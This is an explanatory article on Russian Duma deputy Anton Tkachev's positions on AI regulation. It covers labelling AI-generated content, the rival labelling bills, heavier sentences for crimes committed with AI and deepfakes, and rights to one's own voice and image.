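# Anton Tkachev on AI regulation and the labelling of AI-generated content in Russia

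## Who Anton Tkachev is and what a Duma deputy can do about AI

Anton Tkachev (Антон Ткачёв) is a deputy of the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, who works on information technology and often speaks about artificial intelligence. He belongs to New People (Новые люди), a party that the businessman Alexey Nechaev founded in 2020. In the Duma's eighth convocation (2021–2026), Tkachev was a first deputy chair of the Committee on Information Policy, Information Technologies and Communications (the "information policy committee"). Since November 2026 he has sat on a new committee for digital development and AI.

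Much of the Russian debate he takes part in concerns AI-generated content, meaning text, images, sound or video produced wholly or largely by an AI system. A New People bill of September 2026 refers to material "created or substantially altered" with AI, but Antipov (2026) points out in *Россиянам дадут кнопку против ИИ-контента в рекомендациях* that this wording does not distinguish ordinary editing from serious reworking. For example, if someone films a video and uses a neural network to replace the background, translate the speech or clean up the sound, the bill sets no threshold for deciding whether the result counts as AI content.

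Labelling AI-generated content means marking it so that people can tell AI made or altered it. The mark can be a visible caption, a spoken notice or a signal inside the file that software reads. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made imitation of a person's face, voice or actions. An AI-drawn landscape is AI-generated content but not a deepfake, and a rule written for one category may not suit the other.

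### From Voronezh to the information policy committee

Tkachev studied at the Plekhanov Russian University of Economics in Moscow and then worked at its centre for the digital economy. In 2020 and 2021 he was secretary of the New People branch in Voronezh, a region in the south-west of Russia. The party fought its first Duma election in September 2021 and won 5.3% of the vote and 13 seats. Tkachev took over one of those seats on 27 October 2021, after Sergey Chudaev resigned within days of getting it to concentrate on work in the region of Udmurtia.

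Half of the Duma's 450 deputies enter through party lists. Voters choose a party, and when one of its list deputies leaves, another candidate from the same list takes the seat without a by-election. The party leadership has a large say in choosing the replacement. Tkachev got his seat as a replacement in both of his terms.

His committee handled bills on the internet, the media and information technology, so it was the natural place for many AI proposals. Its chair in the summer of 2026 was Sergei Boyarsky. A first deputy chair helps run a committee and is an obvious person for reporters to call. In July 2026 alone, Tkachev spoke to the press about copyright in AI training, labelling and fraudsters who use AI. The party describes his field more broadly as IT, the digital economy and new technologies, according to *«Новые люди» передадут вакантный мандат в Госдуме бывшему депутату Ткачеву*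 (2026) in the business daily Kommersant.

### Out of the Duma and back again

In the September 2026 election, Tkachev headed his party's regional group No. 3, which covered the Belgorod, Voronezh and Kursk regions. A party list has a national section and a set of regional groups, and the top candidate in a group gets a seat only if the party's result is strong enough. New People's result was not strong enough for Tkachev to get one, so he was not a deputy when the ninth convocation first sat on 30 September. РИА Новости's *Новые люди" утвердили состав фракции в новом созыве Госдумы* (2026) reports that the party's faction had confirmed its membership at 19 deputies the day before.

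Tkachev was out of the Duma for about five weeks. Ilya Gorbashev, elected on the New People list, gave up his seat by written statement, becoming the third deputy to leave the new Duma early. On 29 October the party announced that its central committee had chosen Tkachev to replace him. The Central Election Commission gave him the seat on 3 November, according to *ЦИК передал вакантный мандат депутата Госдумы Антону Ткачеву* (2026) in parliament's own newspaper, Парламентская газета.

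Tkachev was not a deputy from 30 September to 3 November, so he could not introduce bills or vote on them. Any comments he made to reporters in those weeks were those of a former deputy.

On 17 November the Duma voted to add him to the Committee on Digital Development and Artificial Intelligence (the AI committee), which it had created at its first sitting. Парламентская газета's *Депутат Ткачев вошел в состав Комитета Госдумы по цифровому развитию* (2026) lists nine members: Alexander Ivachev, Marina Kim, Zurab Makiev, Anton Nemkin, Vladimir Pechenkin, Alexander Sidyakin, Tkachev, Dmitry Shatunov and Alexander Shelkovoy. It mentions no leading post for Tkachev. He is now formally closer to AI policy, but apparently without the rank he held on the older committee.

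Tkachev shares his first name with two other deputies who comment on AI, Anton Nemkin and Anton Gorelkin. Russian headlines often drop first names or leave out the speaker, and it is easy to credit one of the three with another's opinion.

### How a bill becomes law

Any deputy may introduce a bill alone. The Russian constitution gives the same right to the president, the government, the Federation Council (the upper house), individual senators, the regional parliaments and, on matters within their jurisdiction, the two highest courts.

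Sponsors of a bill that affects taxes or would spend federal money must attach the government's written opinion. They can submit the bill even if that opinion is negative, but not without one. A bill that changes the Criminal Code, such as one that would impose heavier sentences for crimes committed with AI, needs official opinions from both the government and the Supreme Court before the Duma will consider it.

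The Duma Council, the chamber's steering body, then assigns the bill to a lead committee and circulates it for comment. The committee recommends that the chamber pass or reject it. The recommendation isn't binding, but the chamber usually follows it. At the first reading, deputies vote on the general idea. Those who want changes then send amendments to the committee, which decides which ones to support, and the chamber settles the wording at the second reading. At the third reading, deputies vote on the finished text. A federal law needs 226 of the 450 votes to pass. It then goes to the Federation Council and on to the president, who signs it or sends it back.

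Russia's 2026 framework law on AI shows how quickly a bill can pass when the government sponsors it. Ведомости's *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026) reports that the government introduced the bill on 25 June. The Duma Council circulated it the same day, according to the Duma's notice, *Совет ГД направил в рассылку законопроект о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта*. The first reading was scheduled for 7 July, according to Парламентская газета's *Депутаты рассмотрят законопроект о развитии технологий ИИ* (2026). The second and third readings took place on 8 July, and the president signed the law on 26 July. The bill took 13 days from introduction to final vote, and deputies had about one day between the first and second readings to get the text changed.

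Bills from deputies have no such assurance. On 10 June 2026 the Duma rejected a bill that would have made labels compulsory on AI-made video. New People has 19 seats and would need another 207 votes to pass a bill, so Tkachev and his colleagues depend on the support of larger factions and, in practice, of the government.

### Signing, amending, writing and commenting

Sponsoring a bill is the most clearly documented thing a deputy can do about AI. Each bill has a text, a date, a list of sponsors and a number. The last digit of the number shows the convocation, with -8 for the Duma of 2021 to 2026 and -9 for the next one. A sponsor commits to specific wording, which the Duma eventually has to deal with.

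An amendment to someone else's bill can matter more than a bill of one's own, because the other bill may already be on its way to becoming law, but it is harder to follow from outside. On 8 July, the day of the final vote on the AI law, Nechaev said that New People had prepared an amendment on copyright. He wanted AI developers to pay for the works they use (Рассейкина, 2026, *Нечаев указал на уязвимость авторских прав при использовании ИИ*). Рассейкина attributes the amendment to the faction as a whole, so her report is not evidence that Tkachev drafted it.

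There is some reason to think Tkachev would have written the party's amendment differently. Three days later he told the state news service Vesti that copyright was a matter for the Civil Code and still needed work. He argued that clear rules now could be a trap, because Russian developers would obey them while competitors in the West and Asia might not, and Russia could end up as a "donor" of valuable information (Мамров, 2026, *В Госдуме намерены доработать вопрос об авторских правах в законе об ИИ*). Nechaev wanted to protect authors' income, while Tkachev worried about handicapping Russian developers. These aims are compatible in principle, but they can conflict.

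A deputy can also write to a ministry, which has to answer but does not have to do what the deputy asks. The letter may lead to a draft rule or a refusal. The idea appears in the Duma's register of bills only if someone later turns it into a bill. In news reports, a deputy who "proposed" something to a minister has usually sent a letter of this kind.

A deputy can also comment to the press, which takes little effort. Such comments account for a good deal of what Russian media present as the Duma's position on AI. The standard headline opens with "В Госдуме", literally "in the State Duma", followed by a plural verb with no subject, such as "they proposed", "they supported" or "they called for". For example, according to the headline of Mamrov's report, the Duma intends to do more work on copyright in the AI law, but the text beneath it is a single interview with Tkachev.

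The defence ministry's television channel, Zvezda, used the same form on 28 July 2026 in *В Госдуме поддержали идею сделать ИИ отягчающим обстоятельством для преступников*. The headline states that the Duma supported making the use of AI an aggravating circumstance, which a court must weigh towards a heavier sentence. The support came from Tkachev, who remarked that fraudsters make active use of AI, but a reader could easily take the headline to mean that the Duma had voted. In September, Lenta.ru's *В Госдуме призвали не допустить потери контроля человека над ИИ* (2026) attributed to "the Duma" a call not to let humans lose control of AI. The call came from Nemkin, who also said that stopping or artificially slowing the technology would be the wrong answer.

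A deputy's comments show what he thinks, or at least what he is willing to defend in public, and some also indicate what is coming. Парламентская газета's *Депутат Боярский* (2026) reports that on 6 July Boyarsky told journalists the Duma might take up the AI bill before the end of the session. He chaired the information policy committee and was in a position to know, and two days later the bill had passed. By contrast, Tkachev's remark about aggravating circumstances records only his approval of an idea, with no text or timetable attached.

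### Which AI bills carry his signature

On 1 September 2026, in the last weeks of the old Duma, deputies from Tkachev's party, New People, submitted Bill No. 1330069-8, which would require websites to let users keep AI-made or substantially AI-altered material out of their automatic recommendation feeds. The bill would add a clause to Article 10.2-2 of Russia's main information law. Since 2023, that article has required websites to tell users when they rely on recommendation algorithms and to publish the rules by which these work.

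The bill covers text, images, sound and video, although the news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ) mentioned only music in its headline, *В Госдуму внесли проект о возможности отключать ИИ-музыку в рекомендациях* (2026). The sponsors stress that the filter would not block anything. A user who turned it on could still search for an AI-made song, open a direct link to it or play it from a saved collection. Besides the missing threshold, Antipov notes that the bill has no separate rules for advertising and paid promotion, and that platforms would have to find a reliable way to tell where an uploaded file came from.

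The second gap is more serious. The bill does not formally depend on compulsory labelling, but without labels, platforms would have to guess which files to filter, and they would sometimes filter human-made files and miss AI-generated ones.

The bill went to the information policy committee on 2 September, while Tkachev was still a first deputy chair there. If both houses pass it and the president signs it, it will take effect on 1 September 2027. ComNews' *Депутаты предложили дать возможность убирать ИИ-контент из рекомендаций* (2026) gives the same date.

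It is unconfirmed whether Tkachev signed the bill. Antipov and ПРАЙМ both describe the sponsors as New People deputies led by Vladislav Davankov, then a deputy speaker of the Duma, and name nobody else. ComNews mentions only the party. Tkachev was a sitting deputy at the time and the bill fell within his subject area, so his signature would not be surprising, but his party membership does not prove that he signed. No other AI bill is confirmed as his either, though he may have signed some. The list of sponsors in the Duma's bill database would show whether he signed each bill.

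## Whether AI-generated content should carry a label

Tkachev was cautious about labelling in his clearest statement on it, which he made in the Vesti interview of 11 July 2026, three days after the Duma passed the 2026 AI law. He called labelling a delicate matter because "we" would obey the rules and label content while "they" would not. "They" are presumably developers in the West and Asia, whom he had just mentioned when discussing copyright. Mamrov also quotes him as saying that labelling is currently a right under the new law, and that platforms need to prepare technically so that people can use it.

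These two reasons for holding back point to different policies later on. If the problem is that platforms aren't ready, compulsory labels become reasonable once they are, but technical work in Russia won't help if the problem is that foreigners won't comply. Tkachev did not say which reason mattered more to him. He expected government decrees to settle many of the details because the technology changes quickly. He also said it was wrong either to hurry or to slow down, which leaves the timetable open.

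There is no confirmed statement by Tkachev on labels from before July 2026, so it is unclear whether he ever thought differently. In October 2025 the radio station Govorit Moskva ran a headline about support in the Duma for labelling AI content, but the headline doesn't name any deputy.

Other members of his committee did call for compulsory labels. In 2024 Anton Nemkin said that Russian AI services should be the first required to label generated text automatically, according to Realnoe Vremya's *‘Made using AI’*. In July 2025 the committee's chair, Sergei Boyarsky, proposed compulsory labels for text, images and video.

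The proposals since then differ mainly in who has to label the content. To see why this matters, suppose a man in Voronezh uses an American video generator to make a realistic clip of a local bridge collapsing, then posts it on VK, a Russian social network.

### The 2025 labelling bill: websites label video

The labelling bill (No. 1069302-8) reached the Duma on 14 November 2025, according to *Russia*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital legislation. Sostav's *Госдума отклонила законопроект об обязательной маркировке ИИ-контента* (2026) lists Dmitry Gusev, Alexei Zhuravlev and Mikhail Delyagin as the bill's authors. Tkachev is not among them, and no comment by him on the bill is confirmed.

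According to the law firm KKMP's summary, the bill covered only "synthetic video", meaning video that AI had wholly or partly created, altered or processed, producing an image that imitates real objects, people, events or actions. KKMP explicitly says that the bill did not cover images or text, and the bill's title mentions only video, but Sostav reports that it covered all three.

The duty fell on the owners of websites and other online services. They would have had to do two things:

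- show a caption such as "Generated by AI" for the whole length of the video;
- put a machine-readable tag in the file's metadata, recording the use of AI, the date of the tag and the identity of the site's owner.

The tag had to survive copying and downloading, and nobody was to be able to remove it without special tools.

Under this bill, VK would have had to label the bridge clip, whichever country the model came from, because the duty applied to the site showing the video. The man who uploaded the clip would not have had to tell VK how he made it, so VK would have had to find out from a mark left by the generator or with detection software. KKMP expected site owners to need automatic checks on new videos and a review of the ones they already hosted.

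A companion bill (No. 1069331-8) proposed fines for site owners of 10,000 to 50,000 roubles for individuals, 100,000 to 200,000 for officials and 200,000 to 500,000 for companies. The Duma returned it on 28 November 2025 because it lacked the government's written opinion. Unless the sponsors later resubmitted the companion bill, the main bill went to a vote with a duty but no specific fine for breaching it.

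In April 2026 the information policy committee recommended rejecting the measure, and the Duma did so on 10 June. Gusev told the chamber that 70% of citizens could not tell AI-made video from real video. A week earlier, a Vesti headline had cited the media manager Alexei Goreslavsky as saying that most users could recognise AI content. Gusev also said that people who posted unmarked AI videos on social media would be responsible for them, and that the measure would need no extra spending.

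Neither claim fits KKMP's reading of the text. The bill made site owners responsible, and they would have had to pay for the checks. Anton Gorelkin, who spoke against the bill, called it hard to implement and objected that the authors had not decided at what stage the label would be added or how anyone would answer for its accuracy. The mismatch between Gusev's own description and the bill supports his objection.

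How Tkachev voted, in the committee or in the chamber, is unconfirmed.

### The 2026 AI law: authors may label

The government retreated from compulsory labels in the spring of 2026. In March the digital ministry published a draft AI law with a clause on labelling audiovisual material. According to www1.ru (2026), the draft made this labelling mandatory on online platforms.

The bill that the government sent to the Duma on 25 June was milder. Moskva 24 reported in *В России могут обязать соцсети давать авторам возможность маркировать ИИ-контент* (2026) that social networks might have to let authors label their AI content, and that an agreement would set the content, format and procedure. Authors would decide whether to use the label.

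Deputies could have changed this clause before the final vote, but Tkachev's description of it three days later matches the June version. Of the four designs, only this one has become law, and it is the only one he is confirmed to have commented on. It came from the government, so he did not sponsor it.

In the bridge example, VK would give the man a way to mark his clip as AI-made. He might use it if he made the clip as a joke or to show off the software, but he won't if he wants people to believe that the bridge fell. The feed filter that New People deputies proposed in September would miss the unlabelled clip if it relied only on voluntary labels.

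A voluntary label still has some use. It lets honest authors avoid misleading anyone, and it requires platforms to build the tools that a compulsory system would later need. Realnoe Vremya's *Labelling AI-generated content* describes large companies voluntarily labelling AI-made material while deputies were still drafting a law.

### The Communist bill: model providers label

On 18 August 2026, deputies from the Communist faction submitted Bill No. 1317978-8. It would require anyone who provides access to a large AI model to label material that people create or alter with it. The government would set the format and procedure for labelling. The sponsors wanted to protect the public from disinformation and reduce crimes that rely on AI-made material, according to РИА Новости's *В Госдуму внесен проект о маркировке ИИ контента* (2026).

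This bill covers much more than video. It also removes the need to detect AI-generated content, a problem that the 2025 bill left to websites, because a provider knows when its own model made a file and can mark it straight away. The newspaper Ведомости highlighted the proposed shift of labelling to AI generation services in its headline, *Маркировку контента предложили переложить на сервисы ИИ-генерации* (2026).

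Tkachev belongs to another faction and did not sponsor the bill. His July interview came five weeks before it, so he was not responding to it, and there is no confirmed later comment from him on the bill. It was introduced in the last weeks of the old Duma, and there is no confirmed vote on it.

The bridge clip would probably go unlabelled. Russian authorities have little power over an American company with no staff or assets in Russia, although they could try to block its service. They might have more success with a Russian website that resold access to the American model, if a court agreed that the reseller was "giving access". If the man had downloaded an open model and run it on his own computer, there would be no service to add a mark. VK would have no duty under this bill unless it offered a large model itself.

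### Labelling human-made work instead

In March 2026, Gorelkin proposed labelling what people make without AI instead, much as a shop labels farm produce. He told the news agency TASS that AI already produced more than half of the content on social platforms, and that the share might grow to 90%, at which point labelling every AI-generated post would lose its meaning.

Two more members of the information policy committee took up the idea in August. Andrei Svintsov, a deputy chair, said that work on this approach was under way, according to Govorit Moskva's *Депутат ГД назвал бессмысленной идею маркировки ИИ-контента* (2026). Marina Kim, a first deputy chair, compared the future label to the one on vegetables grown without pesticides. Vesti's *В ГД не исключили, что скоро придется маркировать контент, созданный без ИИ* (2026) shows that she was only speculating. No bill of this kind has been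 confirmed, nor has any comment from Tkachev on the idea.

If everyone were honest, labelling AI-made files would separate them from human-made ones just as well as labelling the human-made files. But under a rule that AI content needs a label, the man in Voronezh can deceive people by leaving the label off. If human-made work carries the label instead, he has to claim falsely that a person made his work, and someone could check that claim and punish him for it.

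The burden, however, shifts to people who don't use AI. A witness who filmed a real bridge collapse would have to prove that her video was genuine, and until she did, it would look as doubtful as the fake. Viewers could infer very little from a missing label until most genuine footage had one. Someone would also have to check the footage, and Gorelkin's comparison with farm produce and Kim's with vegetables leave open who that would be.

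Svintsov opposes AI labels because, he argues, even an ordinary photo filter is a primitive form of AI, so everything would end up with a label. But by that standard, very few photographs would qualify as made without AI. Lawmakers would need to decide how much AI is too much whether they label AI content or content made without it.

### Would Russians comply while foreigners did not?

Tkachev argued that Russia should not rush into a compulsory labelling rule because Russians would obey it and foreigners would not, which would put Russia at a disadvantage. He did not spell out every step of this argument.

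The first step in Tkachev's argument depends on who "we" are. Large Russian companies would probably comply, since the state can fine them. Anonymous users are less likely to, and Gorelkin argues that fraudsters in particular would ignore the rule. Tkachev's claim is plausible for AI developers and platforms but much weaker for the people who post.

His claim about foreigners is too broad. South Korea requires notice of synthetic content and China has ministry-level rules, according to legal scholar Vladimir Nikishin's survey of foreign regulation, *Регулирование генеративного ИИ в целях противодействия распространению фейковой информации за рубежом* (2026). Some foreign platforms also have their own rules. YouTube announced it would require creators to disclose altered or synthetic material, with a label in the video's description and a more prominent one for sensitive topics such as elections,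 according to ForkLog's *YouTube to label videos created with AI*.

The example of the United States better supports Tkachev's position. According to *Международный опыт распознавания и маркировки ИИ-контента* (2026), a review for a Russian government working group on deepfakes, the country has no single federal law on labelling AI-generated content, although California has led the way among the states. Foreign rules also exist mainly for foreign audiences. Many foreign companies label such content, but Russian viewers may not see the label. For example, if someone saves a video from YouTube and uploads it to VK, the label in YouTube's description is lost.

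It is less obvious why unequal compliance would hurt Russia. Tkachev's worry about copyright was that Russia would give away valuable information. He described no such harm for labels, and a caption on a video gives competitors no information. Users who dislike the caption might switch to foreign generators, or viewers used to labels might assume that an unlabelled foreign clip is real. Both worries are reasonable, but Tkachev would need evidence that the harms outweigh the benefit of labels.

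Even if he is right about all of this, his conclusion depends on how the labelling duty is designed. His argument works best against a duty on model providers, such as the Communist bill or Nemkin's 2024 proposal. Russian AI services would have to mark their output, while an American competitor could carry on as before. A duty on platforms avoids much of this problem, because VK would have to label the bridge clip whether a Russian or an American model made it. The 2025 bill had that advantage, and Tkachev does not explain in this argument why Russia should do without it.

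A duty on platforms would also create inequality, because Russian social networks would pay for detection systems while foreign ones might not. These systems would also miss some foreign clips, particularly if the uploader had removed the generator's mark. Tkachev's other reason, that platforms need time to prepare, is more convincing here than his complaint about foreigners.

### Too much content, and fraudsters who won't label it

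When the committee opposed the 2025 bill in April, Gorelkin objected that "we would have to label 90% of the entire internet" and that scammers would not label anything, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026).

The 90% figure is doubtful. In March, Gorelkin had given it as a possible future share of content on social platforms, and put the current share at more than half. In August, Kim said that AI was involved in up to 70% of online content, compared with 20% earlier. These figures may measure different things, since a fully generated video and a photo with a filter both involve AI in some sense.

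The amount of content that needs a label depends on the definition. A law could cover only realistic video of events that never happened, which would include the bridge clip and exclude most filters. The 2025 bill was less precise. It required the result to imitate something real, but it also covered video that AI had merely "processed", and KKMP could not tell whether that included noise removal or colour correction. The definition should be rewritten, but its vagueness is a weak reason to give up on labels.

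Gorelkin's point about scammers is a strong objection to any system that relies on people to label their own work, including the option in the 2026 AI law. It is a weaker objection to the 2025 bill, which put the duty on the website. VK would have been responsible even if a scammer didn't label a fake, although a scammer who hid the signs of AI well might still have fooled its software. Labels were never likely to stop determined criminals, and Tkachev has separately backed heavier sentences for crimes committed with AI.

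There is also a case for labels beyond preventing fraud. When Boyarsky proposed compulsory labels in 2025, he was talking about media outlets that use AI to produce their material. "A person has the right to know who wrote the text," he said in www1.ru's *Created by Non-Humans* (2025). Realnoe Vremya's *AI content labelling* reports that half of Russians consider such measures necessary, although all the experts it interviewed thought it impossible to label everything.

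Labelling rules are much easier to apply to news outlets than to scammers, because outlets have names, addresses and reputations, and their editors know whether AI wrote an article. A label on a Russian news story would inform Russian readers even if no foreign outlet used one, so unequal compliance is a weak objection here. Yet none of the four designs handles AI-written news well. The 2025 bill left out text, and the 2026 AI law lets the author decide whether to label. The Communist bill would have the AI service add a mark, but an editor could remove it by copying the text into another program.

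Tkachev's confirmed public statements do not answer the right-to-know argument. The closest is a September 2026 comment on students' work, reported in RT's *В ГД рассказали, как контролировать применение ИИ в работах студентов* (2026). He thought that strict rules on AI in education could, for now, limit researchers unnecessarily. He preferred general principles at the federal level, with universities setting their own detailed rules, and suggested that teachers talk with students more and judge how well they understand their work. That may be a better test than a label when the author is present, but someone watching a video of a bridge collapse on VK cannot question whoever made it.

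## Deepfakes, cloned voices and AI in election campaigns

Tkachev wants criminal law to deal with fraudsters, who won't label their fakes. On 28 July 2026 he told Zvezda that courts should treat the use of AI in a crime as an aggravating circumstance. He was backing a plan by the Investigative Committee, the federal agency that investigates serious crimes. Its head, Alexander Bastrykin, had just described the plan to the Interfax news agency. The plan also covers VPN services and proxy servers, which people use to disguise their location or open blocked sites.

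Tkachev said that fraudsters already misuse AI to fake the voices and images of people's relatives, and that Ukraine's military units for psychological operations misuse it to make deepfakes, which he called fairly good. He also said people increasingly trust technology automatically and don't check the source.

He then compared AI to a pistol. He argued that a pistol is normal in sport shooting but an aggravating circumstance when someone uses it to kill, and that the same should apply to AI.

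He added that he had proposed this change earlier, during work on "the relevant bill". Zvezda doesn't identify that bill, and there is no confirmed text of his proposal. If he meant the 2026 AI law, it could not have made the change, because only a separate law can amend the Criminal Code. Others had raised the idea before. President Putin told officials in April 2025 to study it, according to *Сенатор Шейкин оценил идею сделать применение ИИ отягчающим фактором при клевете* (Грудцинов, 2026).

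The same day, Tkachev described a narrower version to TASS. Илюхин (2026), in *Закон об отягчении приговора за преступления с ИИ и VPN могут принять*, quotes him as saying that using these technologies is not a crime in itself and that millions of people use them lawfully every day. In his view, the heavier sentence should apply in particular when technology helps offenders hide their traces or bypass security systems. He thought the law might pass in the autumn, once the new Duma had started work.

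### Superintelligent AI in criminal hands

At the end of his comments to Zvezda, Tkachev cited a recent statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI was approaching the "technological singularity", the point at which a system becomes superintelligent and fully autonomous. Tkachev said that criminals with such a tool would pose a qualitatively different level of danger.

The pistol comparison fits this case badly because a fully autonomous system, unlike a pistol, would make at least some of its own decisions. If it caused harm that nobody intended, a court would have to find a person to hold responsible before an aggravating circumstance could matter. Antipov's *ИИ станет отягчающим фактором* (2026) reports that Bastrykin, who has given this problem a little more thought, believes investigators need to establish what caused the harm, what the person who started the system did and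 what the user's motives were.

Tkachev was talking only about criminals misusing AI. He did not discuss people losing control of it, or what developers should do before releasing such a system. His remark, made at the end of an interview about sentencing, is his only confirmed statement on severe AI risk and is weak evidence of what he thinks about it.

### Does AI make the crime more dangerous?

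The list of aggravating circumstances in Article 63 of the Criminal Code is exhaustive, as the retired federal judge Sergei Pashin told Govorit Moskva, so a court cannot treat the use of AI as aggravating unless the law changes. Pashin thought the change was justified because AI makes crimes more dangerous. The list already includes the use of weapons, which gives Tkachev's comparison some basis in law.

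An aggravating circumstance pushes the court towards the upper part of the existing sentencing range without raising the maximum. Under Article 62, someone who confesses or compensates the victim normally cannot get more than two-thirds of the maximum prison term, but this limit applies only if there are no aggravating circumstances. For such an offender, the ceiling for an offence with a five-year maximum would rise from three years and four months to five years.

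A fraudster can clone a young man's voice from clips on social media, phone his grandmother and ask her for money after an invented car accident. Fraudsters ran this scheme long before AI, but she could then notice that the voice was wrong, and the clone removes that check. According to Ноговицина (2026), in *Депутат Госдумы пояснил, как распознать дипфейк*, Valery Seleznev, a deputy from the LDPR party, has cited data from Russia's financial monitoring agency that 90% of people cannot tell a fake from the real thing. It is unclear how the agency measured this. Seleznev advises asking the caller something only the real person would know, such as a pet's name, and calling back on a trusted channel if the caller can't answer. This helps people who remember to do it, but they may forget when they are frightened.

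AI makes this crime more dangerous because it raises the chance that the victim will pay and lets the fraudster repeat the trick on other families with little effort. Deputy Alexander Tolmachev said in Life.ru's *Нейросеть подпишет приговор* (2026) that digital tools let offenders target many victims in a short time.

Suppose another fraudster writes a letter promising an investment return of 30% a month and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling. AI adds almost nothing to this fraud, because the victim falls for the promised return, and a spellchecker or a literate friend could have corrected the letter just as well. AI would add more if the fraudster barely knew Russian, or had the chatbot write 10,000 letters, each adapted to its recipient.

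Tkachev did not separate these cases in his statement to Zvezda. He said that any tool in a criminal's hands is a weapon, so even the spelling correction would count as an aggravating circumstance. But a pistol is built to injure, and the law restricts who may own one, while people use chatbots for homework and recipes. A telephone would be a closer comparison, and few people would want a fraudster to get a longer sentence merely for using a telephone.

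His statement to TASS doesn't cover the spelling correction, but it may not cover the cloned voice either. The clone doesn't hide the fraudster's traces. It gets round a security system if a bank identifies customers by voice, but not, in the usual sense, if it fools a grandmother into thinking she hears her grandson. Tkachev gave these situations only as examples, so he may well have meant to include the clone, which was one of his examples that day. A better test is whether AI made the crime more likely to succeed, more harmful or harder to detect.

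### Would a heavier sentence deter fraudsters?

Bastrykin argues that Russia needs a general rule partly for its preventive effect, and Tolmachev wants offenders to know that AI will add to their sentence. But a fraudster who doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to care about a longer sentence.

If a hypothetical fraudster has a 1% chance of conviction and faces three years in prison, his expected punishment is about 11 days. Raising the sentence to four years would increase that to about 15 days, while keeping it at three years and doubling the chance of conviction would increase it to about 22. Real fraudsters don't calculate this way, but criminologists have generally found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity.

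The lawyer Andrei Knyazev took a similar view in Казаков (2026), *Эксперт заявил, что признание ИИ отягчающим обстоятельством снизит преступность*. He thought heavier sentences would probably help, but specialised police units with younger, technically skilled staff would help more. He also pointed out that many offenders are abroad. The Ukrainian units Tkachev mentioned are the extreme case, since Russian sentencing rules will hardly influence a foreign military in wartime.

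Investigators may also be unable to prove that the voice on a fraudulent call was synthetic unless someone recorded the call or the police found the fraudster's software. Artem Sheikin, a senator who broadly supports heavier liability, has said that the authorities must settle how to prove both the use of AI and its connection with the crime.

A heavier sentence can be fair even if it deters nobody, because a more dangerous crime may deserve more punishment. Tkachev's argument to Zvezda was mostly of this kind, and it is stronger than the case for deterrence. It justifies punishing the voice cloner more severely than the man with the corrected letter, though it gives no reason to expect fewer cloned-voice calls to grandmothers.

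### The proposals of July to September 2026

At least four proposals for heavier sentences were under discussion between July and September 2026, but none is confirmed as Tkachev's. The one he publicly backed came from the Investigative Committee, which cannot introduce bills itself. Аргументы и факты's *СК предложил считать отягчающим фактором использование ИИ при преступлении* (2026) shows that on 25 June the agency was already calling for a change to Article 63.

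| Proposal | Sponsor | What would count | Latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill No. 1288702-8 | LDPR deputies led by Leonid Slutsky, and senators Elena Afanasyeva and Vadim Dengin | AI-made or technically processed audiovisual material that imitates a real person or presents an invented one | Submitted on 14 July |
| Investigative Committee draft | No confirmed sponsor in parliament | Any crime committed with information technology, including AI | Drafted by 28 July |
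| August bill | Unconfirmed | Crimes committed with AI and deepfakes | Submitted by 12 August |
| Interior Ministry amendments | The ministry, working with the Justice Ministry and other agencies | AI use in particular offences, including slander, unlawful access to data and malware | In preparation on 25 September |

The LDPR bill most clearly separates the fraudster who cloned the grandson from the one who corrected a letter. Бадич (2026), in *Использование преступниками дипфейков предложили признать отягчающим обстоятельством*, explains that the bill covers material showing a specific person saying or doing something they never said or did. The cloned grandson fits this description, but a corrected letter doesn't because it isn't audiovisual material. The bill also covers fakes made without AI, which makes sense because the grandmother loses the same money whichever software the fraudster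 used.

The government had objected to similar bills in July 2024 and August 2025, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko wrote that its position had not changed. Козлова (2026), *В Думу внесен законопроект, по которому дипфейки при совершении преступлений станут отягчающим обстоятельством*, reports the government's argument that, because no other Russian law regulates deepfakes, putting the term into the Criminal Code first could lead courts to apply it wrongly. The objection has some merit, but the bill describes the forbidden material in a full sentence that a court could use.

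The Investigative Committee's draft is much wider. Bastrykin says it should cover cases in which technology was the main means of committing the crime or multiplied the harm, and that merely using a phone or computer would not automatically bring a heavier sentence. On that reading, the spelling correction would not increase the sentence. But his proposed wording refers only to a crime committed "with the use of" information and communication technologies, including AI, which could describe almost any modern fraud. He also wants the rule to cover all acts without exception, according to Москва 24's *Бастрыкин выступил за отягчение приговора за преступления с ИИ и VPN* (2026). The limits he describes should be in the law itself, because judges will apply its text and may not have read his interview.

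There is little information on the August bill. Ведомости's *В Госдуму внесли проект об ужесточении наказания за дипфейки* (2026) describes it as increasing criminal liability for crimes committed with AI and deepfakes.

The September proposal works differently. Lenta.ru called it an aggravating circumstance, but Grudtsinov describes it as a "qualifying element", which creates a more serious version of one offence with its own, usually higher, range of sentences. Bastrykin objects that adding such elements article by article would leave gaps, and that detailed wording would soon be out of date. The Supreme Court prefers the article-by-article approach. In its opinion on the LDPR bill, it noted that few criminal cases have involved AI and suggested writing deepfakes into particular offences such as fraud.

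The court's approach fits Tkachev's best example better than the plan he endorsed does. Parliament could set a higher penalty for fraud that imitates a real person, without deciding how to treat a chatbot's help in every murder or theft. Tkachev's autumn forecast has not yet come true, as there is no confirmed vote on any of the four proposals.

### A right to one's own voice and image

There is no confirmed statement by Tkachev on a civil right to one's voice or image. Such a right would let a person control who imitates them, even when the imitation is not part of a crime. Article 152.1 of Russia's Civil Code already requires consent to publish or use a person's image, with exceptions such as use in the public interest.

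In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt, and the penalty may be prison. In a civil case, the person imitated sues and may only need to show that the defendant used the image without permission. The court can order the defendant to remove the material or pay compensation. A company that cloned an actor's voice for an advert might not have committed a crime, but the actor could sue it if there were a civil right to one's voice.

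Lenta.ru reports that in November 2026 the singer Ilya Altukhov, a finalist of the television contest *The Voice*, accused the channel Dozhd of making a deepfake with his face for a news programme. If he is right, a civil claim suits his complaint well, because he knows whom to sue. But Dozhd works from exile, so he might have trouble enforcing a Russian court's judgment even if he won.

A civil right would help less with the call to the grandmother. Her grandson could sue over the use of his voice, and she could sue to get her money back, but only if somebody identified the caller. Like labelling rules, civil law is most useful against broadcasters, advertisers and other companies that a claimant can identify.

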